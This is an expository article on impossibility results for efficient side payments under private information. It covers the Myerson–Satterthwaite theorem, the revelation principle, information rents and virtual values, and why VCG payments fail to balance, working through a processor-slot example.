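# Impossibility results for efficient side payments under private information

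## Side payments, private valuations and the four requirements

A side payment is money, or some other transferable reward, that one party gives another to change what the other does. For example, neighbours can pay a factory to shut down at night, or one firm can pay another to release a reservation. Whenever an action is worth more to one party than it costs the other, some payment would leave both better off. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead to good decisions when people hold private information, includes a family of theorems on when the parties can fail to agree on such a payment. The best known is from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983). It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item, with possible valuations spread continuously over overlapping ranges. Under these conditions,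 no bargaining procedure brings about every worthwhile trade unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone has to take part at an expected loss.

### Bargaining when both sides know the stakes

The older, optimistic view comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which considers a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys three more tons of crops, which sell for $1 a ton. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the herd cut back to two, so keeping the steer still costs him $3 in forgone payment. The law therefore determines only who pays whom. Under either rule, the cattle-raiser keeps the steer exactly when it earns more than $3 over its other costs.

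Under the Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it, resources end up in efficient use however the law first distributes the rights, provided that agents are rational and there are no transaction costs. Some economists regard this as close to a tautology, since people who negotiate efficiently will reach efficient outcomes. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, sensibly concluded that the theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely.

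An efficient agreement is likely in Coase's example because the farmer and the cattle-raiser can both read the crop loss off the same table. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd beforehand to extract a bigger payment, but he treated this as a preliminary step that leaves the final herd unchanged. If only the farmer knows what the crop is worth and only the cattle-raiser knows what the steer earns, both have a reason to misreport. When paying for a smaller herd, the farmer gains by understating the damage, and the cattle-raiser gains by overstating the lost earnings. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) argued that these incentives to misreport are one source of the transaction costs that Coase had left unexplained.

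### A slot on a shared processor

The proofs use a smaller example. One agent holds a slot on a shared processor and would lose c by giving it up. Another agent would gain v from having it. If they agree on a payment p, the holder gains p − c and the other agent gains v − p. These gains add up to v − c whatever p is, so the payment only divides the surplus. With c = 0.25 and v = 0.75, any payment between those two numbers benefits both agents, and the deal creates a surplus of 0.5.

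The same analysis applies beyond processors, to any act that costs one agent c, benefits another by v, and will not happen without an agreement. A deal at price p again gives the two agents p − c and v − p, the same payoffs as those of a seller who values an object at c and a buyer who values it at v. The theorems on trade between one buyer and one seller therefore apply directly to payments for cooperative acts. For instance, when the law does not make the cattle-raiser liable, the farmer is the buyer, the absence of the third steer is the object, v is the value of the crop saved, and c is the profit the steer would have brought. From here on, the holder of the slot is the seller and the other agent is the buyer.

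The translation needs some assumptions about the agents. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) set them out in the textbook *Multiagent Systems* under the name of quasilinear utility. An agent's payoff is its valuation of the decision minus what it pays. The valuation does not vary with the agent's wealth, and the agent does not care about payments between others. They add risk neutrality, meaning an agent cares only about its average payoff, and a common scale, so that a unit of money moves a unit of utility from one agent to the other. The standard model also makes each valuation depend only on the agent's own information, which excludes cases where the seller privately knows that the slot is faulty.

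The seller knows c and the buyer knows v. Each treats the other's valuation as a random draw from a probability distribution, called the prior, that both know. In the slot example, c and v are independent and uniform on [0,1], so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Economists call an agent's private valuation its type.

An observer who could see both valuations would move the slot exactly when v exceeds c. This is the first best. For a buyer with valuation v, the expected gain from trading with every seller whose cost is lower is the integral of v − c over c from 0 to v, which is v²/2. Averaging over buyers gives

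∫₀¹ (v²/2) dv = 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's figures for the same case provide a check. The buyer has the higher valuation half the time, and the average gap is then 1/3.

This 1/6 measures the gains from trade. Social welfare is the valuation of whoever ends up with the slot, whether that is the buyer or the seller. Without trade, expected welfare is 1/2, the seller's average valuation, and the first best raises it to 2/3.

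### Splitting the difference

A natural way to reach the first best is to ask both agents for their valuations, transfer the slot if the buyer's report is higher, and set the price halfway between the two reports. If both agents report honestly, every worthwhile trade happens and they split the surplus equally.

With c = 0.25 and v = 0.75 again, honest reports give a price of 0.5 and a gain of 0.25 for each party. If the seller claims a cost of 0.5 while the buyer stays honest, the price rises to 0.625 and the seller's gain to 0.375. If the buyer claims a valuation of 0.5 while the seller stays honest, the price falls to 0.375 and the buyer's gain rises to 0.375.

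Neither agent can see the other's valuation, of course, so a false report also risks killing a good deal. The risk turns out to be worth taking. A buyer who reports r to an honest seller gets the slot whenever c is below r, and then pays (r + c)/2. Its expected gain is

∫₀ʳ (v − (r + c)/2) dc = vr − 3r²/4,

which is largest at r = 2v/3. At that report the buyer expects v²/3, against v²/4 from honesty. Every buyer type therefore gains a third more by reporting two thirds of its valuation, and for v = 0.75 the best report is 0.5. The seller's problem is the mirror image: its best report is (1 + 2c)/3, which is also 0.5 when c = 0.25.

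Shading prevents the deals with smaller gains. If the buyer's valuation is 0.6 instead, the buyer reports 0.4, the seller still reports 0.5, and a deal worth 0.35 does not happen. These reports are best replies to an honest counterpart, but a sophisticated agent would expect the other side to shade its report too. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) worked out an equilibrium in which both sides shade, which is discussed in the section on known distributions.

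### What the rules have to satisfy

Perhaps splitting the difference is just a bad rule. To ask whether a better one exists, we need to define what a rule is and list what we want from it.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' actions into a decision and payments. In a direct mechanism, each agent's only action is to report a valuation. For each pair of reports, the mechanism specifies q(c, v), the probability that the slot changes hands, and what the buyer pays and the seller receives. Four requirements recur throughout the literature.

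Efficiency means that q is 1 whenever v exceeds c and 0 whenever c exceeds v, where v and c are the true valuations. This definition doesn't include payments, so a mechanism can be efficient even if some of the money goes to a third party.

Incentive compatibility means that honest reporting is in each agent's interest, and it comes in two strengths. Write x(c, v) for what the seller receives. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible for the seller if

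x(c, v) − c·q(c, v) ≥ x(c′, v) − c·q(c′, v)

for every true cost c, every false report c′ and every report v by the buyer. Honesty is then best whatever the other side does. Bayesian incentive compatibility asks for the same inequality only on average over v, with an honest buyer. The Bayesian version is the weaker demand, and it leans on the prior, since the seller cannot compute the average without knowing how likely each v is. An impossibility theorem that assumes only the Bayesian version is correspondingly stronger.

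For comparison, suppose the price is fixed at 0.5 and the slot changes hands only if both agents accept. Neither agent can influence the price, so honesty is a dominant strategy, but the rule misses every deal in which both valuations lie on the same side of 0.5, such as c = 0.1 and v = 0.4. Its expected gains are 1/8, which is 75% of the first-best gains from trade. Its expected social welfare is 5/8, which is about 94% of the first-best 2/3. Percentages of "value lost" in this literature therefore depend on which of the two measures is used.

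The participation constraint, or individual rationality, requires that taking part leave an agent no worse off than staying out. How strict it is depends on when the agent makes the comparison. Pommey (2024), in *A Short Introduction to Mechanism Design*, separates three stages: ex ante, before anyone knows any valuation; interim, when each agent knows only its own; and ex post, when everyone knows everything.

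If a rule always moves the slot at a price of 0.5, both agents break even on average ex ante, so neither has a reason to refuse. But at the interim stage, a seller who has learned that c = 0.9 expects to lose 0.4 and refuses. A second example adds a broker to the earlier fixed-price rule. A buyer who accepts pays the broker 0.25 at once, whether or not the slot arrives, and the broker pays the seller 0.5 if the seller accepts too. A buyer with v above 0.5 gets the slot half the time and expects a positive gain of v/2 − 0.25, so the interim constraint holds. The ex post constraint fails because half of these buyers pay 0.25 and don't get the slot.

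Myerson and Satterthwaite impose the interim constraint and explicitly do not require the ex post one. The interim constraint suits agents who already know their own valuations when they start bargaining. Agents who can commit to a mechanism before they learn their valuations face only the ex ante constraint. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, connected this case with the Coase theorem.

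Budget balance is strict if payments sum to zero for every pair of valuations, and weak if the mechanism may keep money but never adds any. A looser version requires balance only in expectation. The broker just described meets the looser version, since it takes in 0.125 and pays out 0.125 in expectation, but it fails even weak balance because it loses 0.25 on every deal that goes through. Pommey justifies the requirement by saying that the interesting question is whether an efficient market can exist without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite's model has strict balance built in, because its only payment goes from buyer to seller.

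If no mechanism meets all four requirements, the sensible target is the second best, which is the largest expected gains any mechanism can achieve while meeting the three requirements other than efficiency. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes six notions of efficiency, according to the stage at which welfare is judged and whether incentive constraints are taken into account.

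### The revelation principle

A theorem about direct, truthful mechanisms also covers procedures in which agents haggle, make and withdraw offers, bluff, wait, and hire mediators, as real agents usually do instead of reporting a valuation directly. This follows from the revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s and early 1980s.

An equilibrium of a bargaining game is a pair of strategies in which each agent does best given what the other is doing. The seller's strategy specifies how to play for each cost c, and the buyer's for each valuation v. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can build a direct mechanism that takes reports of c and v, computes how those two types would have played, and imposes the resulting outcome. A seller with cost c who reports c′ gets the outcome of playing as a c′ seller in the original game. The seller could already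 have played that way, and in equilibrium it would have been no better off. The same holds for the buyer, so honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and for every pair of valuations the slot and the money end up where they did in the original game.

Myerson's lecture illustrates the construction with an example. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal probability, and a mediator sets the price halfway between their reported valuations. Against an honest buyer, a seller with valuation $0 expects $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming $80. In one equilibrium the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, so trade takes place only with a $100 buyer, at $90. The equivalent truthful mechanism ignores the seller's report and offers the buyer the object at $90, which favors the seller just as the equilibrium does.

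Myerson could confine the search to truthful mechanisms in which both sides take part willingly. He found that every such mechanism misses a mutually beneficial trade with probability at least 1/12, so no equilibrium of any mediation plan does better. By the same reasoning, the 1983 theorem applies not only to sealed reports but to every bargaining procedure that either party can refuse to join.

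Shoham and Leyton-Brown advise caution in using the revelation principle to design real systems. The direct mechanism has to compute every agent's strategy, which can be very hard, and the agents have to disclose their valuations in full. It may also have dishonest equilibria that the original mechanism lacked. These are good reasons not to run a direct mechanism, but the impossibility result still holds, because its proof does not require anyone to run one. The result does depend on the assumption that agents play an equilibrium. It does not cover agents who are more honest than their interests dictate or who cannot work out a profitable lie, and such agents may do better or worse than the theorem allows.

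## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

By the revelation principle, we only need to check truthful direct mechanisms. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any efficient mechanism of this kind must give the buyer and seller gains that add up to more than the trade is worth. Their proof also gives a formula for the difference.

### The hypotheses

The seller's cost c lies between a₁ and b₁, and the buyer's valuation v lies between a₂ and b₂. Write F₁(t) for the probability that c is at most t, F₂(t) for the probability that v is at most t, and f₁ and f₂ for the corresponding densities. The theorem assumes that:

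- c and v are independent;
- each density is continuous and positive on its whole interval;
- the interiors of the two intervals overlap;
- both agents are risk neutral, and their utility is linear in money.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible and interim individually rational without an outside subsidy. The slot example meets all four assumptions.

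The theorem holds even without strict budget balance. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states it for mechanisms that need only avoid a loss on average, so even a broker who uses profits on some deals to cover losses on others can't make trade efficient.

### The price of honesty

Let Q₁(c) be the probability that a seller who reports c gives up the slot, averaged over the buyer's valuations, and let U₁(c) be the expected gain of an honest seller with cost c. If this seller reports c′ instead, it gets the same expected payment as an honest c′ seller and gives up the slot equally often. The only difference is that giving it up costs c rather than c′. The lie therefore yields U₁(c′) + (c′ − c)Q₁(c′). (This step uses independence: the seller's own cost carries no information about v, so both types of seller face the same odds.) Honesty is a best reply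 only if

U₁(c) ≥ U₁(c′) + (c′ − c)Q₁(c′).

The c′ seller must not gain from reporting c either. For c′ above c, the two conditions together give

(c′ − c)Q₁(c) ≥ U₁(c) − U₁(c′) ≥ (c′ − c)Q₁(c′).

It follows that a seller with a higher cost cannot trade more often than one with a lower cost. And if we let c′ approach c, we see that the seller's expected gain falls, as its cost rises, at a rate equal to its probability of trading. Adding up these changes from the highest cost downwards gives

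U₁(c) = U₁(b₁) + ∫ Q₁(t) dt, with t running from c to b₁.

The same argument for the buyer, whose gain rises with its valuation, gives

U₂(v) = U₂(a₂) + ∫ Q₂(t) dt, with t running from a₂ to v.

Each integral is an information rent, the gain an agent must receive so that it does not imitate a type less eager to trade. The rents depend on the trading rule, not on the payments. Once that rule is fixed, the designer can choose only U₁(b₁) and U₂(a₂), the gains of the seller who values the slot most and the buyer who values it least. These types are the worst off, so every type is willing to take part if neither gain is negative.

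In the slot example, an efficient mechanism gives the slot to a buyer with valuation v whenever c is below v, which happens with probability v. The buyer's rent is then v²/2, which is also the entire expected surplus from trading with this buyer, as we saw when calculating the first best. The seller's rent is (1 − c)²/2, which is the entire expected surplus from trading with that seller. Inducing both agents to be honest therefore requires paying out the full surplus twice. The rents average 1/6 for each agent, or 1/3 in total, while the expected surplus from trade is only 1/6.

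### Virtual values

The same accounting works for any trading rule q. If the slot moves slightly more often at cost t, every seller with a cost below t needs a larger rent, and these sellers make up a fraction F₁(t) of the total. The seller's average rent is therefore the integral of F₁(t)Q₁(t), and the buyer's is the integral of (1 − F₂(t))Q₂(t). Payments between the agents cancel out, so whatever remains of the expected surplus after these rents goes to the worst-off types:

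U₁(b₁) + U₂(a₂) = E{ q(c, v) · [ (v − (1 − F₂(v))/f₂(v)) − (c + F₁(c)/f₁(c)) ] }

where E is the average over both valuations. The terms in round brackets are the agents' virtual values. The buyer's virtual value is its valuation minus the extra rent that trading with it creates for buyers with higher valuations. The seller's is its cost plus the extra rent for sellers with lower costs. If everyone is to take part willingly, the right-hand side must not be negative.

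With uniform valuations, the virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2c, and their difference, the virtual surplus, is 2(v − c − 1/2). The deal from the previous section, with c = 0.25 and v = 0.75, creates a surplus of 0.5 and a virtual surplus of zero, so its surplus just covers the rents it causes. A deal with a smaller gap between v and c causes more rent than surplus. The participation constraint therefore requires the gap to average at least 1/2 across the deals that go through, but under the efficient rule it averages only 1/3.

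Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved the converse. If a trading rule passes the virtual-value test and more eager types never trade less often, then there are payments that make traders willing to participate and report truthfully, even if the rule is inefficient. We can therefore search for the best feasible mechanism by looking at trading rules alone and work out the payments later.

### The size of the deficit

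Under the efficient rule, a seller with cost t trades with probability 1 − F₂(t), and a buyer with valuation t trades with probability F₁(t). Both average rents are therefore integrals of the same expression, F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)), which is the probability that the seller's cost is below t and the buyer's valuation is above t.

So is the surplus. When v exceeds c, the gain v − c is the length of the stretch between them, and we get its average by adding up, over all t, the probability that t falls in that stretch. The only difference is in the ranges. The surplus integral runs from a₁ to b₂, the seller's rent from a₁ to b₁, and the buyer's rent from a₂ to b₂. Together the rents use up the whole surplus and then count the range from a₂ to b₁ a second time. What remains for the worst-off types is

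U₁(b₁) + U₂(a₂) = −∫ F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) dt, with t running from a₂ to b₁.

If the intervals overlap, the integral is positive. At least one of the worst-off types then expects a loss and refuses to take part, which proves the theorem. The VCG mechanism, covered in the next section, gives another way to derive the same deficit.

The integral is also the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. An outsider could pay it as a lump sum to persuade the agents to participate. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a broker who instead subsidizes individual deals has to spend at least as much on average.

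For the slot, the subsidy is

∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6,

which equals the whole first-best gains from trade. The formula gives the same result whenever both valuations range over the same interval, whatever their distributions, because the range from a₂ to b₁ is then the full range of the surplus integral. The money isn't wasted, since the agents receive it, but someone has to be willing to provide it. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) mentions platforms that subsidize transactions and public agencies that fund matching programs.

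### When both sides know that trade is worthwhile

Suppose the seller's cost is never above 0.4 and the buyer's valuation is never below 0.6. Trade is then always efficient, and the agents always trade at a fixed price of 0.5. Neither has a reason to misreport, because no report changes the decision or the price. Even the worst-off types gain 0.1 each. The formula gives the same total. When a₂ is above b₁, the integral runs from a₂ down to b₁, across the gap between the intervals, and the sum left for the worst-off types is a₂ − b₁, which is 0.2 here. The agents still don't know each other's valuations, but the efficient decision doesn't depend on them, so the mechanism doesn't have to pay the agents to reveal them.

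Efficient trade can require a subsidy even when trade is very likely to be worthwhile. Suppose the seller's cost is still uniform on [0,1], but the buyer's valuation moves up by a half, so that it is uniform on [0.5,1.5]. Trade is now efficient seven times out of eight, yet the necessary subsidy rises from 0.17 to 0.27, because even the most reluctant types now trade often, which makes it more tempting for eager types to imitate them. The subsidy falls relative to the gains from trade, which rise to 0.52, but it reaches zero only when the buyer's range has moved up by a full unit and no longer overlaps the seller's.

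### When only a few valuations are possible

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed with a counterexample that the theorem also needs the assumption of positive densities. The seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's valuation is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. The ranges overlap, but trade is efficient only when the cost is 1 and the valuation is 3. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both accept, achieves this outcome without a subsidy.

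The general proof fails because there are no types in between to imitate. A seller with cost 1 can only pretend to have cost 4, and then it never trades, so it needs no rent. If we spread even a tiny amount of probability over both entire intervals, full efficiency becomes impossible again. The subsidy given by the formula is then close to 0.5, which is nearly the entire expected surplus. Yet the price of 2 still captures almost all the gains, because the new types are rare. The subsidy needed for full efficiency can therefore be large even when very little is lost without it.

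Having only two possible valuations per agent does not always help. *Optimal Bilateral Trade of Multiple Objects* (Eilat and Paunzer, 2008) gives an example in which the seller's cost is 0 or 11 and the buyer's valuation is 1 or 12, again with equal probabilities. Trade is efficient for every pair except a cost of 11 with a valuation of 1, and the expected surplus is 3.5. But now the reluctant types, a seller with cost 11 and a buyer with valuation 1, trade half the time. An eager agent who imitates a reluctant one gains 11 with probability 1/2, so it needs a rent of 5.5. Each agent is eager half the time, so the expected rents total 5.5, which is 2 more than the surplus. The budget balances if the two kinds of trade with a surplus of only 1 take place with probability 0.6, since expected rents and surplus are then both 3.3.

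Othman and Sandholm (2009), in *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, estimated how often efficient trade is possible. They fixed the efficient trading rule and used a linear program to search for payments that satisfied the incentive, participation and no-deficit constraints. With a buyer whose valuation was 1 or 3 and a seller whose valuation was 0 or 2, they drew 30,000 random pairs of probabilities, and about 85% allowed efficient trade. The failures occurred where the buyer was likely to have the high valuation and the seller the low one. If these two probabilities are equal, for instance, the surplus covers the rents only when each is at most 2/3.

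They then gave each agent k possible valuations, evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and interleaved with the other agent's. With probabilities based on the uniform distribution, efficient trade was possible for k below 5 and impossible for k of 5 or more. For each of the other distributions, they drew 5,000 random instances. "Arbitrary" below means independently random probabilities. In the "opposite normal" case, the means of the two normal distributions add up to 1.

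| Share of instances allowing efficient trade | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 97.4% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| Independent normal | 99.4% | 70.2% | 31.7% |
| Identical normal | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Opposite normal | 97.3% | 56.5% | 33.7% |

As Othman and Sandholm note, many of the instances at k = 10 pass because they contain little worthwhile trade, so the higher shares there are less encouraging than they look. They also describe the subsidies in the failing cases as relatively small. With 20 valuations per agent, the average subsidy was 0.089 for identical normal distributions, 0.119 for the uniform one and 0.203 for opposite normals. These subsidies are small compared with valuations of up to 1, but not compared with the gains from trade, which are only 1/6 in the continuous uniform case.

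Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2016), in *Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values*, proved that for any finite sets of possible valuations, there are strictly positive probabilities that make efficient trade feasible. But the designer does not choose the probabilities. If both agents know that a job on the processor is either urgent or routine, the discrete exception may well apply. If valuations can be any whole number of cents up to $100, the continuous theorem is probably the better guide, even though no computer stores a true continuum.

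### When utility is not linear in money

So far we have assumed that a unit of money is worth the same to an agent however rich it is and whether or not it holds the slot. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found that efficient trade often becomes possible. Without the assumption, money does not measure utility on a common scale, so we can no longer judge efficiency just by comparing v with c. Efficiency now has to mean Pareto efficiency, where no other outcome makes one agent better off without making the other worse off.

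In the main example, an agent of type θ with money m has utility (1 + θ)m if it holds the object and m if it doesn't, so owning the object makes money more valuable. Suppose the buyer and seller each start with 1 unit of money. The mechanism flips a fair coin, and the winner takes the object and all the money. A seller of type 0.25 has utility 1.25 without trade. The lottery gives it an even chance of 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 or nothing, which also averages 1.25. A buyer of type 0.75 goes from 1 to an average of 1.75. The agents don't report their types, so they can't lie about them. The outcome is efficient because money is worth most to whoever holds the object, and separating the two would waste some of that value. If the agents start with unequal amounts, each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its money.

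This utility function is rather special, since few people would bet all their money on a coin toss for a processor slot. The general theorem covers more ordinary preferences. It assumes agents are risk averse and the object is a normal good, meaning an agent will pay more for it when richer. It also assumes a technical condition on how private information affects utility. For every initial division of the money except one, efficient trade is then possible provided that the agents' utilities don't depend too much on their private types.

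The proof distinguishes three cases by how much money the seller has at the start. Keeping the object is efficient for all the types under consideration if the seller is rich enough, and selling it at fixed terms is efficient for all of them if the seller is poor enough. In both cases, as when trade is certain to be worthwhile, the mechanism needs no information about the agents' types. The theorem goes beyond Myerson and Satterthwaite mainly in the intermediate case, where a lottery over who gets the object creates gains that do not exist when utility is linear. The mechanism adjusts the lottery's odds to the agents' reports so that each agent does best by reporting truthfully.

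The closer utility is to linear, the less private information is compatible with efficient trade. In the 2023 version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia report that two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information under empirically grounded assumptions about risk aversion and the elasticity of trade.

Risk aversion also helps in simpler mechanisms. Garratt and Pycia credit Chatterjee and Samuelson with showing that bargaining by simultaneous price offers approaches efficiency as the agents become infinitely risk averse. An agent who shades an offer risks losing a good deal to get a better price, and a very risk-averse agent won't do that. *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders* contains a similar limit result for lotteries between trade at a single price and no trade.

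I expect these effects to matter for a house or a family firm, where the price is a large part of what either side owns. For a processor slot that costs a tiny fraction of each agent's budget, utility is nearly linear over the relevant range, so the original theorem remains a good approximation.

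## VCG payments and why they do not balance

When two agents split the difference between their reports, each can get a better price by lying. William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) found payments that remove this incentive, whatever the other agents report. Economists call the result the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It always chooses the efficient outcome, but its payments rarely sum to zero. In two-party trade, every deal needs a subsidy. When agents compete for something that nobody owns, the mechanism collects money from them.

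### Groves payments

Suppose n agents report what each possible decision is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the decision with the largest total reported value. A Groves scheme then pays agent i the sum of the other agents' reported values for that decision, plus an amount hᵢ that can depend in any way on the other agents' reports but not on i's own.

Agent i's payoff is its true valuation of the decision, plus the others' reported valuations, plus hᵢ. Its report can change this sum only by changing the decision. If i reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the decision that maximizes the sum, so lying cannot increase i's payoff. This holds whatever the other agents report, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

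Clarke's "pivotal" version sets hᵢ to minus the largest total that the others could reach without i. Each agent then pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others. When several bidders want one item, this rule gives Vickrey's second-price auction. The winner pays the second-highest bid because the second-highest bidder would otherwise have received the item. The losers pay nothing because their presence doesn't change who gets it.

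For the processor slot, we can measure valuations relative to no trade, so a trade is worth v to the buyer and −c to the seller. If either agent is absent, there is no trade and the other gets zero, so both h terms are zero. When they trade, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v. Neither can influence its own price, because the other's report determines it.

With c = 0.25 and v = 0.75, the buyer pays 0.25, the seller receives 0.75, and an outsider has to add 0.5. Each agent gains v − c, so their combined gain is twice the surplus, and the deficit on each trade equals the full surplus. The expected deficit is 1/6, the same subsidy as in the previous section.

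### Why other payments do not work

In the slot example, only Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy under the efficient rule. For a given buyer's report v, all seller reports that lead to a trade must bring the same payment, since otherwise the seller would choose the best-paid one. The same is true of all reports that lead to no trade. A seller with a cost just below v must want to trade, and a seller with a cost just above v must not. The payment for trading must therefore exceed the payment for keeping the slot by exactly v. The designer can still add to both payments an amount that depends only on v, which is the h term of a Groves scheme. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

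Green and Laffont (1977) proved that only Groves schemes are both efficient and dominant-strategy incentive compatible when agents may have any valuations, or any continuous valuations. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that narrowing the range of possible valuations usually does not allow other schemes with both properties. Groves schemes remain the only option if each agent's possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. More generally, it is enough that any valuation can change smoothly into any other without leaving the set. Holmström considered this a negative result because Groves transfers need not sum to zero.

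The uniqueness result can fail when there are gaps between the possible valuations. In the earlier example with costs of 1 or 4 and valuations of 0 or 3, a Groves scheme would pay the seller 3 for trading. But because no seller has a cost between 1 and 4, any payment in that range separates the two types of seller, so the fixed price of 2 also works.

Holmström also found an exception in which one agent's valuation has a kink, a sharp peak at the agent's favorite level of a project. Total surplus falls steeply as soon as the project moves away from that level, so the agent would lose more by lying than it would gain from a small bonus proportional to its report. A scheme with such a bonus is therefore truthful but is not a Groves scheme. Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, identified a weaker condition for uniqueness that some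 valuations with kinks also satisfy.

### A test for balance

Let S be the maximal surplus, the total valuation of the efficient decision. Each agent receives the valuations of all the others, so the payments count every valuation n − 1 times, and their sum is

(n − 1)S + h₁ + … + hₙ.

The budget can balance for all reports only if (n − 1)S is a sum of n functions, each independent of a different agent's report.

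For the slot, n is 2 and S is v − c if that is positive and zero otherwise. Balance requires S(c, v) = A(v) + B(c) for some functions A and B. To test this, we can take the four extreme cases in which each valuation is 0 or 1. If S splits in this way, then

S(0, 1) + S(1, 0) = S(0, 0) + S(1, 1),

because both sides equal A(0) + A(1) + B(0) + B(1). But the left side is 1, since a seller with cost 0 and a buyer with valuation 1 create a surplus of 1, and the right side is 0. Whatever h terms the designer chooses, the budget must be off by at least 1/4 in one of these four cases.

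This argument does not depend on participation being voluntary, so even a government that could force both agents to take part could not balance the budget while keeping honesty a dominant strategy. If honesty only has to be best on average, balanced mechanisms exist. The obstacle is then getting agents to join, as the next section explains.

A problem passes the test if trade is always efficient, because S is then v − c, which is a function of v plus a function of c. It also passes if one agent has no private information, because that agent can receive any surplus or cover any deficit from the others' payments. For example, if everyone knows that the seller's cost is 0.3, the buyer can pay 0.3 whenever it wants the slot.

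With three or more agents, balance is sometimes possible even when everyone has private information that matters. Suppose three agents choose the size d of a shared cache, and agent i values it at θᵢd − d²/2, where only i knows θᵢ. The best size is the average of the three θs, and the maximal surplus is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)²/6. Twice this surplus expands into squares such as θ₁² and products such as θ₁θ₂. Each term omits at least one agent's θ, so the designer can assign it to that agent's h. With only two agents, the product θ₁θ₂ involves both, so the test fails.

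### The test when honesty is best only on average

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers all Bayesian mechanisms, including many that are not Groves schemes. *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* (Williams, 1999) proved that any efficient Bayesian mechanism gives each agent, once they know their own valuation, the same expected payoff as some Groves scheme. This fits what we found for trade, where the decision rule determined the information rents and the designer could only add a constant for each agent. Williams could therefore consider only Groves schemes when extending the impossibility theorem to more than two traders.

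*Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) turned the idea into a general test. The test starts from VCG and finds each agent's most reluctant type, the one that gains least from taking part. It then adjusts the payments so that this type exactly breaks even. No efficient, voluntary mechanism can collect more from the agents on average, because any larger charge would make the most reluctant type opt out. If the adjusted VCG mechanism has an expected deficit, so does every other efficient, voluntary mechanism.

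The converse also holds for independent valuations. Krishna and Perry show that if the adjusted mechanism has no expected deficit, an efficient, voluntary mechanism can balance for every combination of valuations. To construct it, they start from a Bayesian mechanism that balances but may leave some agents unwilling to join, then shift fixed sums between the agents until everyone is willing.

In two-party trade, the most reluctant buyer has the lowest valuation, a₂, and the most reluctant seller has the highest cost, b₁. After the adjustment, a buyer who trades pays the larger of c and a₂, and the seller receives the smaller of v and b₁. In the earlier case, where costs are at most 0.4 and valuations are at least 0.6, the buyer pays 0.6 and the seller receives 0.4, so the mechanism runs a surplus. For the slot, a₂ is 0 and b₁ is 1, so the adjustment does not change the payments.

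If the two ranges overlap, the deficit on a deal is the length of the part of the interval from c to v that lies between a₂ and b₁. The average deficit is the subsidy that we derived from information rents in the previous section.

The test gives a different result when nobody owns the item at the start. The most reluctant type then values the item at zero, and VCG never pays anyone to give something up, so it cannot run a deficit. Krishna and Perry mention a company dividing scarce resources among its divisions. If honesty only has to be each division's best choice on average, the company can allocate the resources efficiently and balance its budget without forcing any division to take part.

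### Matching markets

In VCG, each agent's gain is its marginal contribution, which is how much total surplus would fall without that agent. If these contributions add up to more than the surplus, the mechanism runs a deficit. With one buyer and one seller, each contributes the entire surplus, so the deficit equals the surplus.

Competition reduces the marginal contributions, but often not by enough to eliminate the deficit. Suppose two sellers have slots on different processors, A and B, and each would lose 0.2 by giving its slot up. Each of two buyers needs one slot. The first values A at 0.9 and B at 0.7, and the second values A at 0.8 and B at 0.4. The best assignment gives B to the first buyer and A to the second, for a surplus of 1.1. The marginal contributions are 0.5 and 0.4 for the first and second buyers, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the sellers of A and B. They total 1.9, so VCG has a deficit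 of 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, which is most of the surplus.

Delacrétaz, Loertscher and colleagues (2019), in *Two-sided allocation problems, decomposability, and the impossibility of efficient trade*, derived conditions under which the impossibility extends to markets with many buyers and sellers and different kinds of objects. It applies if each trader can be split into units that each trade one object, which turns the market into a one-to-one matching problem. An earlier version, *Two-sided matching, private information, and the impossibility of ex post efficient trade*, states the further assumption that the least efficient types never trade. This assumption matters because, if those types always trade, they can pay enough to cover the deficit, as they can when costs are below 0.4 and valuations are above 0.6.

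### Returning the money

When agents compete for an item that nobody owns, VCG produces a surplus rather than a deficit. If bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 4, the winner pays 8. In an ordinary auction this money goes to the seller, but housemates or a team sharing a computer have no seller. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) therefore look for mechanisms that return as much of it as possible to the agents while remaining efficient, truthful and free of outside funding.

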